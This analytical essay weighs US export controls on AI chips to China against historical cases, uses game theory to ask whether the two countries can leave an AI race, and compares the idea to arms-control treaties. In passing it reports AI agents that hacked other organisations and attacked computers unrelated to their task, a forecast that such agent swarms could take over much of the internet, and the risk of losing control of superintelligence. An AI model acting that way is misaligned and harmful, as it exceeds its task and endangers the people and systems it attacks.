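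C-DAC also never had to make the processors, which were the most difficult part. The PARAM 8000 used British ones. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* reports that later models used processors from Sun Microsystems and then IBM, both American companies. India had shown that it could do without American supercomputers as long as it could buy foreign processors. China faces a harder task with AI chips, because Washington is also trying to deny it memory chips and the machines for making processors.

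India's experience also offers some support for selling. An Indian critic quoted in Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* feared that once the country could get Crays, it would neglect its own computers, and that Washington would then refuse to sell it the latest ones. American supporters of chip sales hope for something similar in China, but Chinese officials can foresee that risk, as the Indian critic did.

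### Commercial satellites

Communications satellites are civilian products, but launching one requires discussions with the rocket's makers. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after take-off. American companies helped investigate this and an earlier failure, and a congressional committee concluded that their advice could have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list, which covers weapons, from March 1999. The law then treated an ordinary commercial product as a weapon, as it would treat AI chips if their sale were regulated like the sale of arms.

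The rule covered sales to allies as well as to China, and a European customer might wait months for permission to see technical documents. European manufacturers advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. In January 2013 Congress let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. Most commercial satellites returned to it in 2014, but the ban on exports to China remained.

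The industry blamed the 1999 law for a collapse in its market share, though estimates of the decline vary widely. A common one is that American companies' share of satellite manufacturing fell from 83% to 50% in the decade after the law. Another is that their share of exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The second period begins four years before the law took effect, so some of that decline may have had other causes. The telecoms crash after 2000 reduced demand, European companies were improving, and customers ordered only about 20 large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change the percentages a lot. The law probably reduced American companies' sales, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

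US export controls on satellites achieved their narrow purpose, because few satellites with American parts flew on Chinese rockets after 1999. They were less successful at holding back China's satellite industry, which built its own satellites and sold complete ones to Nigeria and Venezuela, although Nigeria's failed in orbit after about 18 months. The most useful lesson for chip policy is that most of the commercial harm came from treating allies the same way as China, which Washington could avoid by keeping licences for friendly countries quick and predictable. Unlike satellite customers, who could turn to Europe, a Chinese company refused an Nvidia chip has no European equivalent to buy.

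### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States treated it as a munition, and in practice companies could freely export only products with short keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit version that Americans could use was about 3 × 10²⁶ times harder to break by trying every key.

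The government tried several compromises, including one that would have allowed longer keys if companies gave officials a way to recover them. None lasted, because nobody could keep the software inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. His supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

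The controls probably let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages easily for some extra years. They also left ordinary people less secure, and for longer than anyone intended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Encryption software was hard for governments to control because people could copy it for free. The comparison fits published AI models well but chips poorly, because chips can't be copied that way. A rule against exporting model weights, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would face the same problem once a developer anywhere published a comparable model.

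### Does selling keep a rival dependent?

Governments in all these cases were deciding what to withhold, but supporters of chip sales argue that selling can also help a country stay ahead. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they will have less reason to buy worse Chinese ones, and Huawei will have less money and fewer customers to help it improve. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that American companies need foreign revenue to pay for research on their next products. Liu and Lee (2026) also conclude in *Strategic Stalemates* that export controls often strengthen China's self-reliance.

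Patel reminded Jensen Huang that Tesla's electric cars and Apple's phones sold in China without stopping Chinese companies from building strong rivals. Tesla's Shanghai factory bought most of its parts locally, which strengthened suppliers that its competitors could also use. These cases are good evidence that selling a product does not stop China from learning to make it. But because nobody tried withholding these products, the cases don't show whether that would have worked better.

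Huang's answer ("We are not a car") depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. He said a developer who writes for CUDA can run the result almost anywhere, because several hundred million Nvidia graphics processors are in use and every major cloud company offers them. This attracts developers, who improve the tools, which attracts buyers and, in turn, more developers. Huang compared CUDA to Intel's x86 processor design and Arm's, which have kept their customers for decades because moving software is slow and expensive. He therefore thought the United States should not give up China's many developers.

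Patel replied that Nvidia's most important customers can switch to other chips. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five giant cloud companies, which have the money and engineers to write their own low-level code. Two of the three best models at the time, Claude and Gemini, had arguably been trained on Google's chips, and Anthropic ran its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. OpenAI had developed Triton, a programming tool that can produce code for several kinds of chip. Patel also suggested that AI would soon make switching easier, since a program can quickly test whether a new piece of chip code is correct and fast.

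Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said it had moved to Google's and Amazon's chips because those companies invested billions in it when Nvidia could not. He also said that Nvidia's engineers often make a laboratory's software run twice as fast because they know the chips better than anyone else. Both points are plausible, but the first weakens his argument. If a large investment was enough to get Anthropic to switch from CUDA, the Chinese government can offer its own companies subsidies to do the same and, unlike Google, can also order them to.

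Chinese developers' experience so far suggests that switching to domestic chips is difficult but possible. DeepSeek could not finish a training run on Huawei's chips, but Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). CUDA's hold is probably strongest on universities and small companies, which cannot afford to rewrite their software. It is probably weakest on the large laboratories that train the most capable models, and those are the ones security officials worry about.

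China's state investment in chips also complicates the claim that American controls created its drive to make its own. ITIF lists three national investment funds for the industry, worth 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. As Steinfeld notes, American controls on chips for China hardly existed a decade ago, so the first fund was not a response to them. The restrictions on Huawei and then on the whole industry may partly explain why the later funds were larger.

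Huang's example of a market lost through policy is telecoms equipment. He told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had pushed American manufacturers out of most of the world, so that "we don't control our own telecommunications anymore", but he did not name the policies. Lucent, once the leading American manufacturer, lost most of its value when the telecoms boom ended, and it merged with France's Alcatel in 2006. Export controls played at most a small part in its decline. The example supports a weaker version of his point, that a country that loses an industry will find it hard to rebuild.

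*Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from advanced chips, the company built mobile phone base stations with older ones. Older chips work well enough in a base station, but training a leading AI model takes many more of them than it would of advanced chips.

A customer's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day stop selling. But that threat, which the reversals over the H20 made believable, is also the customer's best reason to find another supplier.

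### What decided the outcomes

Four conditions explain most of the differences between these cases. The table compares them with the position of AI chips at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Earlier cases | AI chips | Effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Few for the fastest computers, hundreds for encryption | One leading designer, one leading manufacturer, three main memory makers | Helps a lot |
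| Speed of ageing | Left Soviet copies out of date, but also overtook the computer thresholds | A chip falls far behind within a few years | Helps, if officials keep revising the limits |
| Allied support | Common lists under CoCom; European rivals for satellites | Separate deals with a few governments | Helps somewhat |
| Buyer's own production | Weak in the Soviet Union; Indian machines used foreign processors | Usable Chinese chips, in small numbers | Helps now, probably less each year |

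The clearest advantage of chip controls is that there are few suppliers. A government can watch a few companies closely, and a customer they refuse cannot buy elsewhere. Controlling encryption was hopeless because a single programmer could become a supplier. CoCom also had to deal with more suppliers, since manufacturers in at least four European countries and Japan made milling machines.

The fast ageing of technology both helps and hinders export controls. A fixed limit on speed soon covers ordinary products, as it did with computers. But a country that copies last year's technology stays a year behind, as the Soviets found, and stockpiled chips lose value. A short delay also matters more when the technology is improving quickly. A few months would matter little to China if AI progress had reached a plateau, as Brookings' 2026 commentary argues in defending looser controls. AI has since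 become much better at attacking computer networks, so this reason for selling no longer holds.

Allied cooperation is harder to secure now than it was during the Cold War. CoCom's members faced a common military threat, and communist countries accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* also cites the isolation of the Soviet and Chinese economies as an important reason for CoCom's success. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that Washington negotiates with each government separately. Delays between American and allied announcements have given Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment.

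The United States partly makes up for this by claiming authority over foreign products that use American technology. Steinfeld counts eight such rules, most written after 2018. The rules work because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. But similar claims caused some of the worst quarrels in CoCom, and they give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts, as European satellite makers did.

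China's ability to make its own chips will probably matter most in the long run. Huawei still produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and its future output depends heavily on foreign machinery and memory. This is why ITIF, which opposes broad bans on chip sales, supports the joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment: "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." A chip sold to China adds to its computing power for a few years, while a lithography machine can make chips for a decade or more. The Soviet shipyard's milling machines were also production equipment, and the West found out about them only after they were in use.

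## Are the two countries caught in a race that neither can leave?

Many American officials believe that the United States cannot slow its AI development because China would not slow down too. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The two countries might still be able to stop together, even if he is right that neither will stop alone. That depends mainly on how much each would gain by racing while the other held back, and on whether each would find out in time if the other cheated.

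### Would you press the button?

The red-button question is whether you would press a button that stopped AI development. In December 2025 the podcast host Steven Bartlett put a version of it to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook. Bartlett's button would permanently shut down every AI company in the world at once (transcript of The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025).

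Russell said he would press a button that paused AI progress for 50 years, because people could use the time to learn how to make AI safe and how to organise society around it. Asked whether he would press one that stopped progress forever, he said "Not yet". He thought there was still a decent chance of avoiding disaster, and told Bartlett to ask him again in a year. When Bartlett made him choose between pressing it now and never, Russell said he was on the fence, then added, "I think I'd probably press it." He doubted that companies would build safe AI unless governments forced them to, and the American government was refusing to regulate.

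Waiting to stop AI permanently is sensible only if stopping it will still be possible next year. Russell still sees great value in AI as a tool for science and business, and a permanent stop would give that up.

Bartlett's button would stop everyone, which no company or government can do. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell saying that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief executive. Russell told Bartlett that the contest between countries was another version of the same race, in which everyone runs towards a cliff while asking the others why nobody is stopping.

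### Three kinds of catch-22

In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, an airman can stop flying combat missions if he is insane, but asking to stop proves that he is sane. The debate over AI and chips has three similar dilemmas, about speed, chips and trust. They are easy to confuse, and some are easier to escape than others.

Bessent had the dilemma about speed in mind. If the United States slows down, China may take the lead, but if it doesn't, both countries risk building AI they cannot control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. He called this "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". He proposed getting well ahead, partly by withholding chips. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months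 making its AI safe and still be ahead.

He went further in Davos in January 2026, saying that if America didn't sell China the chips, slowing down would be "a question of competition between me and Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind (*AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). But a two-year American lead is a generous assumption. If the lead is three to six months, as Parekh estimates, a six-month pause would use up all of it.

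Selling chips to a rival strengthens it, but withholding them encourages it to make its own. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that the latest American rules are likely to slow Chinese developers and are also pushing them towards domestic chips.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, estimates the effects of the two policies. The table shows the projected ratio of American compute to all the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030.

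| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly limit rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

The American lead is larger under strict controls in either column. If the controls themselves cause China to succeed where it would otherwise have struggled, the lead would be fivefold under both policies. On these estimates, strict controls would not reduce the American lead in 2030, but China would have better factories for the years after that. A government's choice therefore depends on whether it worries more about the near future or the more distant one.

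The dilemma about trust is that two rivals seem to need trust before they can reach an agreement, but only a working agreement would give them reason to trust each other. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, come close to stating it when they write that cooperation requires "trust, transparency, and cooperation". But the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I without trusting each other, because each could watch the other's missiles. The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks require only that both governments understand the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes to track chips and limit the FLOP used in training because the parties would not trust each other. If such checks work, the dilemma about trust is in principle the easiest to escape.

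### A worked example

Game theory can show more exactly when two countries are stuck in a race. Suppose each must choose whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one country's score for each combination of choices. The other country faces the same choices and scores. The scores are invented and show only how much a country prefers one outcome to another.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
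|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (stag hunt) | 1 |

In both games, the two countries do better if both hold back than if both race. The games differ only in what a country gets by racing alone.

If racing alone is worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two sensible governments will therefore both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

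If racing alone is worth 2, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch something smaller alone. The best choice now depends on what the rival is likely to do. If it holds back with probability *p*, the expected scores are:

hold back: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

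Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so when *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, is above one half. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should do the same, while one that puts the chance at 40% should race. Two countries that would both much rather stop can therefore end up racing because each fears the other will.

Bessent's remark fits both games, because in both the best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race. We would have to ask him what he would do if China paused to know which game he thinks he is in.

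Inspections can change the result even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both countries have agreed to hold back and one is thinking of cheating. The other will detect this with probability *d*, and both will then go back to racing. The cheater can expect:

4(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating once *d* reaches one third. The inspectors don't have to catch even half of the violations. In a stag hunt, a country has no reason to cheat on a rival that is holding back, but inspections still help reassure each side that the other is holding back.

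The figure of one third assumes that detection comes early enough to cancel the cheater's gains. If the cheater keeps enough of them to end up with 2.5 instead of 1, *d* has to be at least two thirds. If it ends up with more than 3, even certain detection will not deter it. False alarms also raise the *d* required. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country one time in ten and the agreement then collapses, honesty is worth only 2.8, and *d* has to be at least 40%.

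### Three buttons

How pressing a button changes a country's score depends on what the button does. Bartlett's is a global button, which stops everyone. A solo button stops only whoever presses it. A joint button stops both countries once both have pressed it, and until then both keep racing. The next table compares the three using the same scores.

| Button | Rival is unwilling to stop | Rival is willing to stop |
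|---|---|---|
| Global | +2 | −1 in a prisoner's dilemma, +1 in a stag hunt |
| Solo | −1 | −1 in a prisoner's dilemma, +1 in a stag hunt |
| Joint | 0 | +2 |

Pressing the global button helps a country whose rival is racing, because it raises both countries' payoffs from 1 to 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a country whose rival has already stopped would do better to race ahead. Pressing the solo button just means holding back, which always lowers a country's payoff by a point in a prisoner's dilemma and is a gamble in a stag hunt.

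Pressing the joint button never leaves a country worse off in either game. If both countries press it, each goes from 1 to 3, and if only one does, they keep racing and their scores stay the same. Even a government that completely distrusts its rival could therefore press it. Such a button would be hard to build because the two countries would have to define what counts as stopping, check that the other had stopped, and make sure that neither could secretly start again.

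The example also assumes that both countries prefer a joint stop to a continued race, but a country that is confident of winning may not. An essay in Lawfare compares the choice to a footrace that the runners can agree to cancel, with a large prize for the winner and a severe punishment for the loser. The essay argues that if the United States and China are roughly level, each has to take the possibility of losing seriously, which makes cancelling more attractive. A large American lead gives China more reason to agree to a joint stop and the United States less, so the idea should appeal more to Washington as China catches up.

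Real decisions are also less absolute than pressing a button. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic chose its much shorter wait alone, which is about what one would expect from a company with a solo button.

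Anthropic is also in a better position than most to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk nevertheless responded favourably. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to control the pace. According to the blog Continuations, a joint slowdown would even be profitable, because customers are years behind in adopting what current models can do while the cost of racing keeps growing. If so, the American companies are in something closer to a stag hunt. Their government could make them slow down together by passing a law, but no authority can do that for the United States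 and China.

### Which game is it?

Babic and Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, think AI competition is a stag hunt. They wrote their essay shortly after President Trump approved H200 sales, when critics accused him of selling out national security. In a true race, they argue, the competitors want something that only one of them can have and that neither can keep from the other. Their example is the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. AI models are different because one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another's. A company can also refuse to serve foreign customers, as OpenAI did with users in China, although anyone can run DeepSeek's published models.

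For Babic and Wong, the "stag" is partly the profit from developing AI commercially together and partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as escalating a conflict because one side has overestimated the threat from the other. They are right that both countries would gain from these things. But which game the countries are in depends on how each ranks the outcomes, not on whether they can use the same model. Both can benefit from an AI-designed drug, but they can't both have a military advantage over the other. The stag hunt therefore describes trade and accident prevention better than cyberwar.

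Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", but they start from the assumptions of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that understood this would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The developers, hurrying to build something powerful enough to defeat a superpower, could lose control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever controlled the system might become too powerful for democracy to survive at home. A government that took all this seriously should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

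A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the numbers show how. Suppose that a race, whether one country runs it or both do, has a probability *q* of ending in a catastrophe that gives each country a score of −20. Racing alone is then worth:

4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 4 − 24*q*

This is less than 3 when *q* is above 1/24, or about 4%. At a risk of 5%, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to do the same. At 25%, which is the top of Amodei's range for human extinction according to the conversation between Russell and Bartlett, it should hold back if it thinks that likelihood is at least 13%. The score of −20 is arbitrary, and two countries racing might create more danger than one. But people who agree about everything except the size of the risk can reasonably disagree about which game the countries are playing.

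Whether the two countries can leave the race depends in practice on how large their governments think the risk is. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the evidence was "not anywhere near strong enough" to make two competing superpowers pause. There is more evidence now. The Center for American Progress notes that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations. Both companies paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Xi Jinping has since said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent still rejected a pause, but he cited what China would do and did not claim that the danger was small.

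Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic that countries could check on each other, because they expected a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That was more plausible in 2024. The American companies that now use AI to help build newer AI also sell AI to ordinary businesses, and they use the same kinds of chips for both.

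### Is there a finish line?

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the two countries are not in a race at all, because there is no finish line. The space race could be won by being first to put a flag on the Moon. Military AI abilities keep accumulating, so a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently preventing it from doing research.

They also argue that whoever leads tends to help competitors advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000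 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, for use in training their own.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies leak much more slowly. Western leads in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that engineers can't get from a published paper. Chips belong in this group. Leaks are therefore good evidence that a country cannot keep a lead in models by working faster, but not that withholding chips is pointless. If ideas spread within months, a lead in hardware may be the only one that lasts. Arbel and Tokson also say that a sustainable American lead would come from chips, lithography, data centres and electricity.

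A related objection is that the two countries want different things. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who worked in China's technology industry for many years, says Beijing cares less about building the first human-level AI than about getting good-enough AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within ten. He cites its reluctance to buy H200s, arguing that a government rushing to build human-level AI would have taken the better chips, but China preferred to give its own chipmakers customers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also says that the idea of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals.

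The H200 decision is evidence of the Chinese government's priorities, because refusing the chips was a sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about Chinese developers, who ordered them in large numbers. One would also expect a country preparing for a longer race to refuse them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing's strategy as "fast follow", which includes staying close behind in models while catching up in chip production. A country with that strategy may not be racing at full speed now, but it still intends to compete.

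Graylin also calls the claim that China would not slow down "complete BS", because he says China already regulates AI more than Europe does. He says Chinese authorities have checked 700 or 800 models before release, partly for safety and partly for their political messages. Russell makes a similar point about Chinese rules. These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies. But checking finished models doesn't limit how much compute a company may use to train the next one, so it is weak evidence that China would accept such a limit.

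American companies have also promoted the idea of a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies that sell AI to the government, or want less regulation, benefit if politicians believe there is a race to win. The claim may still be true, but talk of a race can make one more likely. Arbel and Tokson describe a "security dilemma", in which each country invests to protect itself and the other sees the investment as a threat. In the stag hunt above, a speech that lowers a rival's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40% is enough to start a race that neither country wanted.

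### Could a short lead be decisive?

One country could gain a lead that the other can never overcome, even if the race has no finish line. Amodei thinks AI may soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to ten million people as capable as Nobel Prize winners. In early 2025 he expected the critical period to be between 2026 and 2030, so he considered China's chances of catching up in chips over 10 or 15 years "almost irrelevant". Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their lead in compute because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI.

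The main reason to think a few months could matter so much is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. If AI's ability doubles every six months, a country six months behind has half the leader's ability. If AI speeds up its own development until ability doubles every month, the same gap leaves the follower with one sixty-fourth. Nobody can measure ability this neatly, but the example shows how a small lead in time could become a large lead in power. Rhodium Group says models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be close to doing so. It sees the fundamental disagreement behind American chip policy as being over whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage.

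Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would keep accelerating. Most technologies bring diminishing returns, and AI would still need more chips and electricity, which take time to supply. If the leader slowed down for these reasons, the follower would catch up soon after its own AI began to improve itself. Graylin adds that even a very intelligent system has to run experiments to learn new things about the world. These are good reasons to expect limits, but the leader might still gain something important before they took effect.

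Even a large lead in ability might not decide a conflict between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman say a decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in military power and a way to stop the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even an AI that was superb at hacking might not be able to disable them. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. He also separates four claims that supporters of racing tend to combine: that a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the country could get it soon enough, and that trying would still be its best choice once China reacted. Evidence that AI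 is improving quickly supports the claims that the advantage is possible and could come soon enough, but does little to support the other two.

The possibility of a decisive lead makes an agreement harder to enforce. If racing alone is worth *L* instead of 4, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when:

*d* ≥ (*L* − 3) ÷ (*L* − 1)

When *L* is 4, this gives one third, as before. Inspectors would have to detect cheating 78% of the time when *L* is 10, and 98% of the time when it is 100. They would also have to detect it quickly, because if a secret lead of three months is enough to win, discovering it after four months is too late.

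## Does refusing to sell chips serve arms control or hinder it?

Refusing to sell chips can help arms control if it makes China willing to accept a limit that the United States would also accept. It can hinder arms control if Chinese leaders conclude that any limit is meant to keep them behind, or if they respond by building a chip industry that nobody outside China can observe. The evidence doesn't yet settle the question, partly because the United States has not publicly offered to relax its controls in return for a limit on AI.

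### What makes arms control succeed

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and conclude that an agreement has to be both desirable and feasible.

Whether governments want an agreement to limit a weapon depends on how useful it is and how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Usefulness usually matters more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but nearly every government has given up gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Governments also want to know that their rivals are showing restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

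Arms control depends on clear rules, a way to check compliance, a small number of parties and governments that are able to comply. A simple rule such as "no gas" worked better than rules that allowed bombing some targets and not others. Rules that people can break by accident are hard to keep. In August 1940, for example, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint both countries had shown towards cities collapsed.

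Arms control is also harder for new technologies because their uses are hard to predict. Before the First World War, European governments banned projectiles that released poison gas. Germany then released chlorine from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Nvidia exploited a similar gap in the first American chip rules with its A800 chip.

### Three treaties

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, mainly to avoid an expensive race to build battleships. It limited total tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the treaty also named the ships each navy had to scrap. The treaty had no inspections, perhaps because a battleship takes years to build and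 is hard to hide. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to most of their bases in the western Pacific. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and also limited submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two small missile defence sites. Each government checked compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The rules were complicated, but only two countries had to accept them, and missile silos are visible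 from space. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the same year. Its rule is much simpler, a total ban on the weapons, but it created no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme into the largest in the world. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Although one of the two countries that mattered most broke the ban, most countries have kept to it, and CNAS counts it as largely successful.

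| Condition | Battleships, 1922 | Missile launchers, 1972 | Biological weapons, 1972 | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High | High | Doubtful | High, with great commercial value too |
| Clear limit | Tonnage and named ships | Number of launchers | Total ban | Possible, but needs regular revision |
| Checking | Ships visible in dockyards | Satellites | None | Partly possible |
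| Parties needed | Five | Two | Nearly every country | Two at first, plus the chip suppliers |

### How compute measures up

The biggest obstacle to limiting compute is its military value, and a government that gave up chips would also lose economic growth. Data centres also don't horrify people the way poison gas does. The best reason for wanting a limit is the danger of accidents that hurt both countries. In his September 2026 essay, written after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, Dario Amodei wrote that a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei has a stake in the industry, but if governments came to believe his forecast, they would see a limit as protection and not only as a sacrifice.

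Limiting future growth would require less sacrifice than giving up chips already in use. Lamberth and Scharre point out that armed forces find it easier to renounce a weapon they don't yet depend on. The two countries could therefore agree to cap the size of training runs and leave today's data centres alone.

A limit on compute can also be clear. A ban on "military AI" would lead to arguments about what counts as AI, while a number of chips or FLOP is as definite as a ship's tonnage. According to the draft superintelligence agreement, models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. But any such number becomes outdated. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months, according to Lamberth and Scharre. At that rate, a developer held to a fixed limit could, after three years, do what would have taken 16 times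 as much compute at the start. The parties would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

Compliance should be easier for AI companies than it was for bomber crews, because a company can hardly do a giant training run by mistake. Companies that rent out chips are more likely to violate the rules by accident, since a customer could split a forbidden run among several of them.

Experts disagree most about verification. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look the same and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who learned enough to catch cheating would therefore also learn military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because inspecting a power station reveals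 little about a country's conventional forces.

This objection is strong against rules about what an AI system may do, but weaker against a limit on chips, because an inspector can count chips without reading the code that runs on them. Ansari finds that checks built into the hardware are possible in principle, though some are much closer to ready than others. Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the chokepoints of technologies that need specialised factories, but ASML and TSMC seem to be chokepoints of that kind.

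The small number of parties favours arms control. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of leading AI laboratories in the two countries at only about two dozen, and few companies make the chips. An agreement could also survive some smuggling. Trained models would be harder to control. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 after 14 months, so a limit on compute would have to work before anyone trained a dangerous model.

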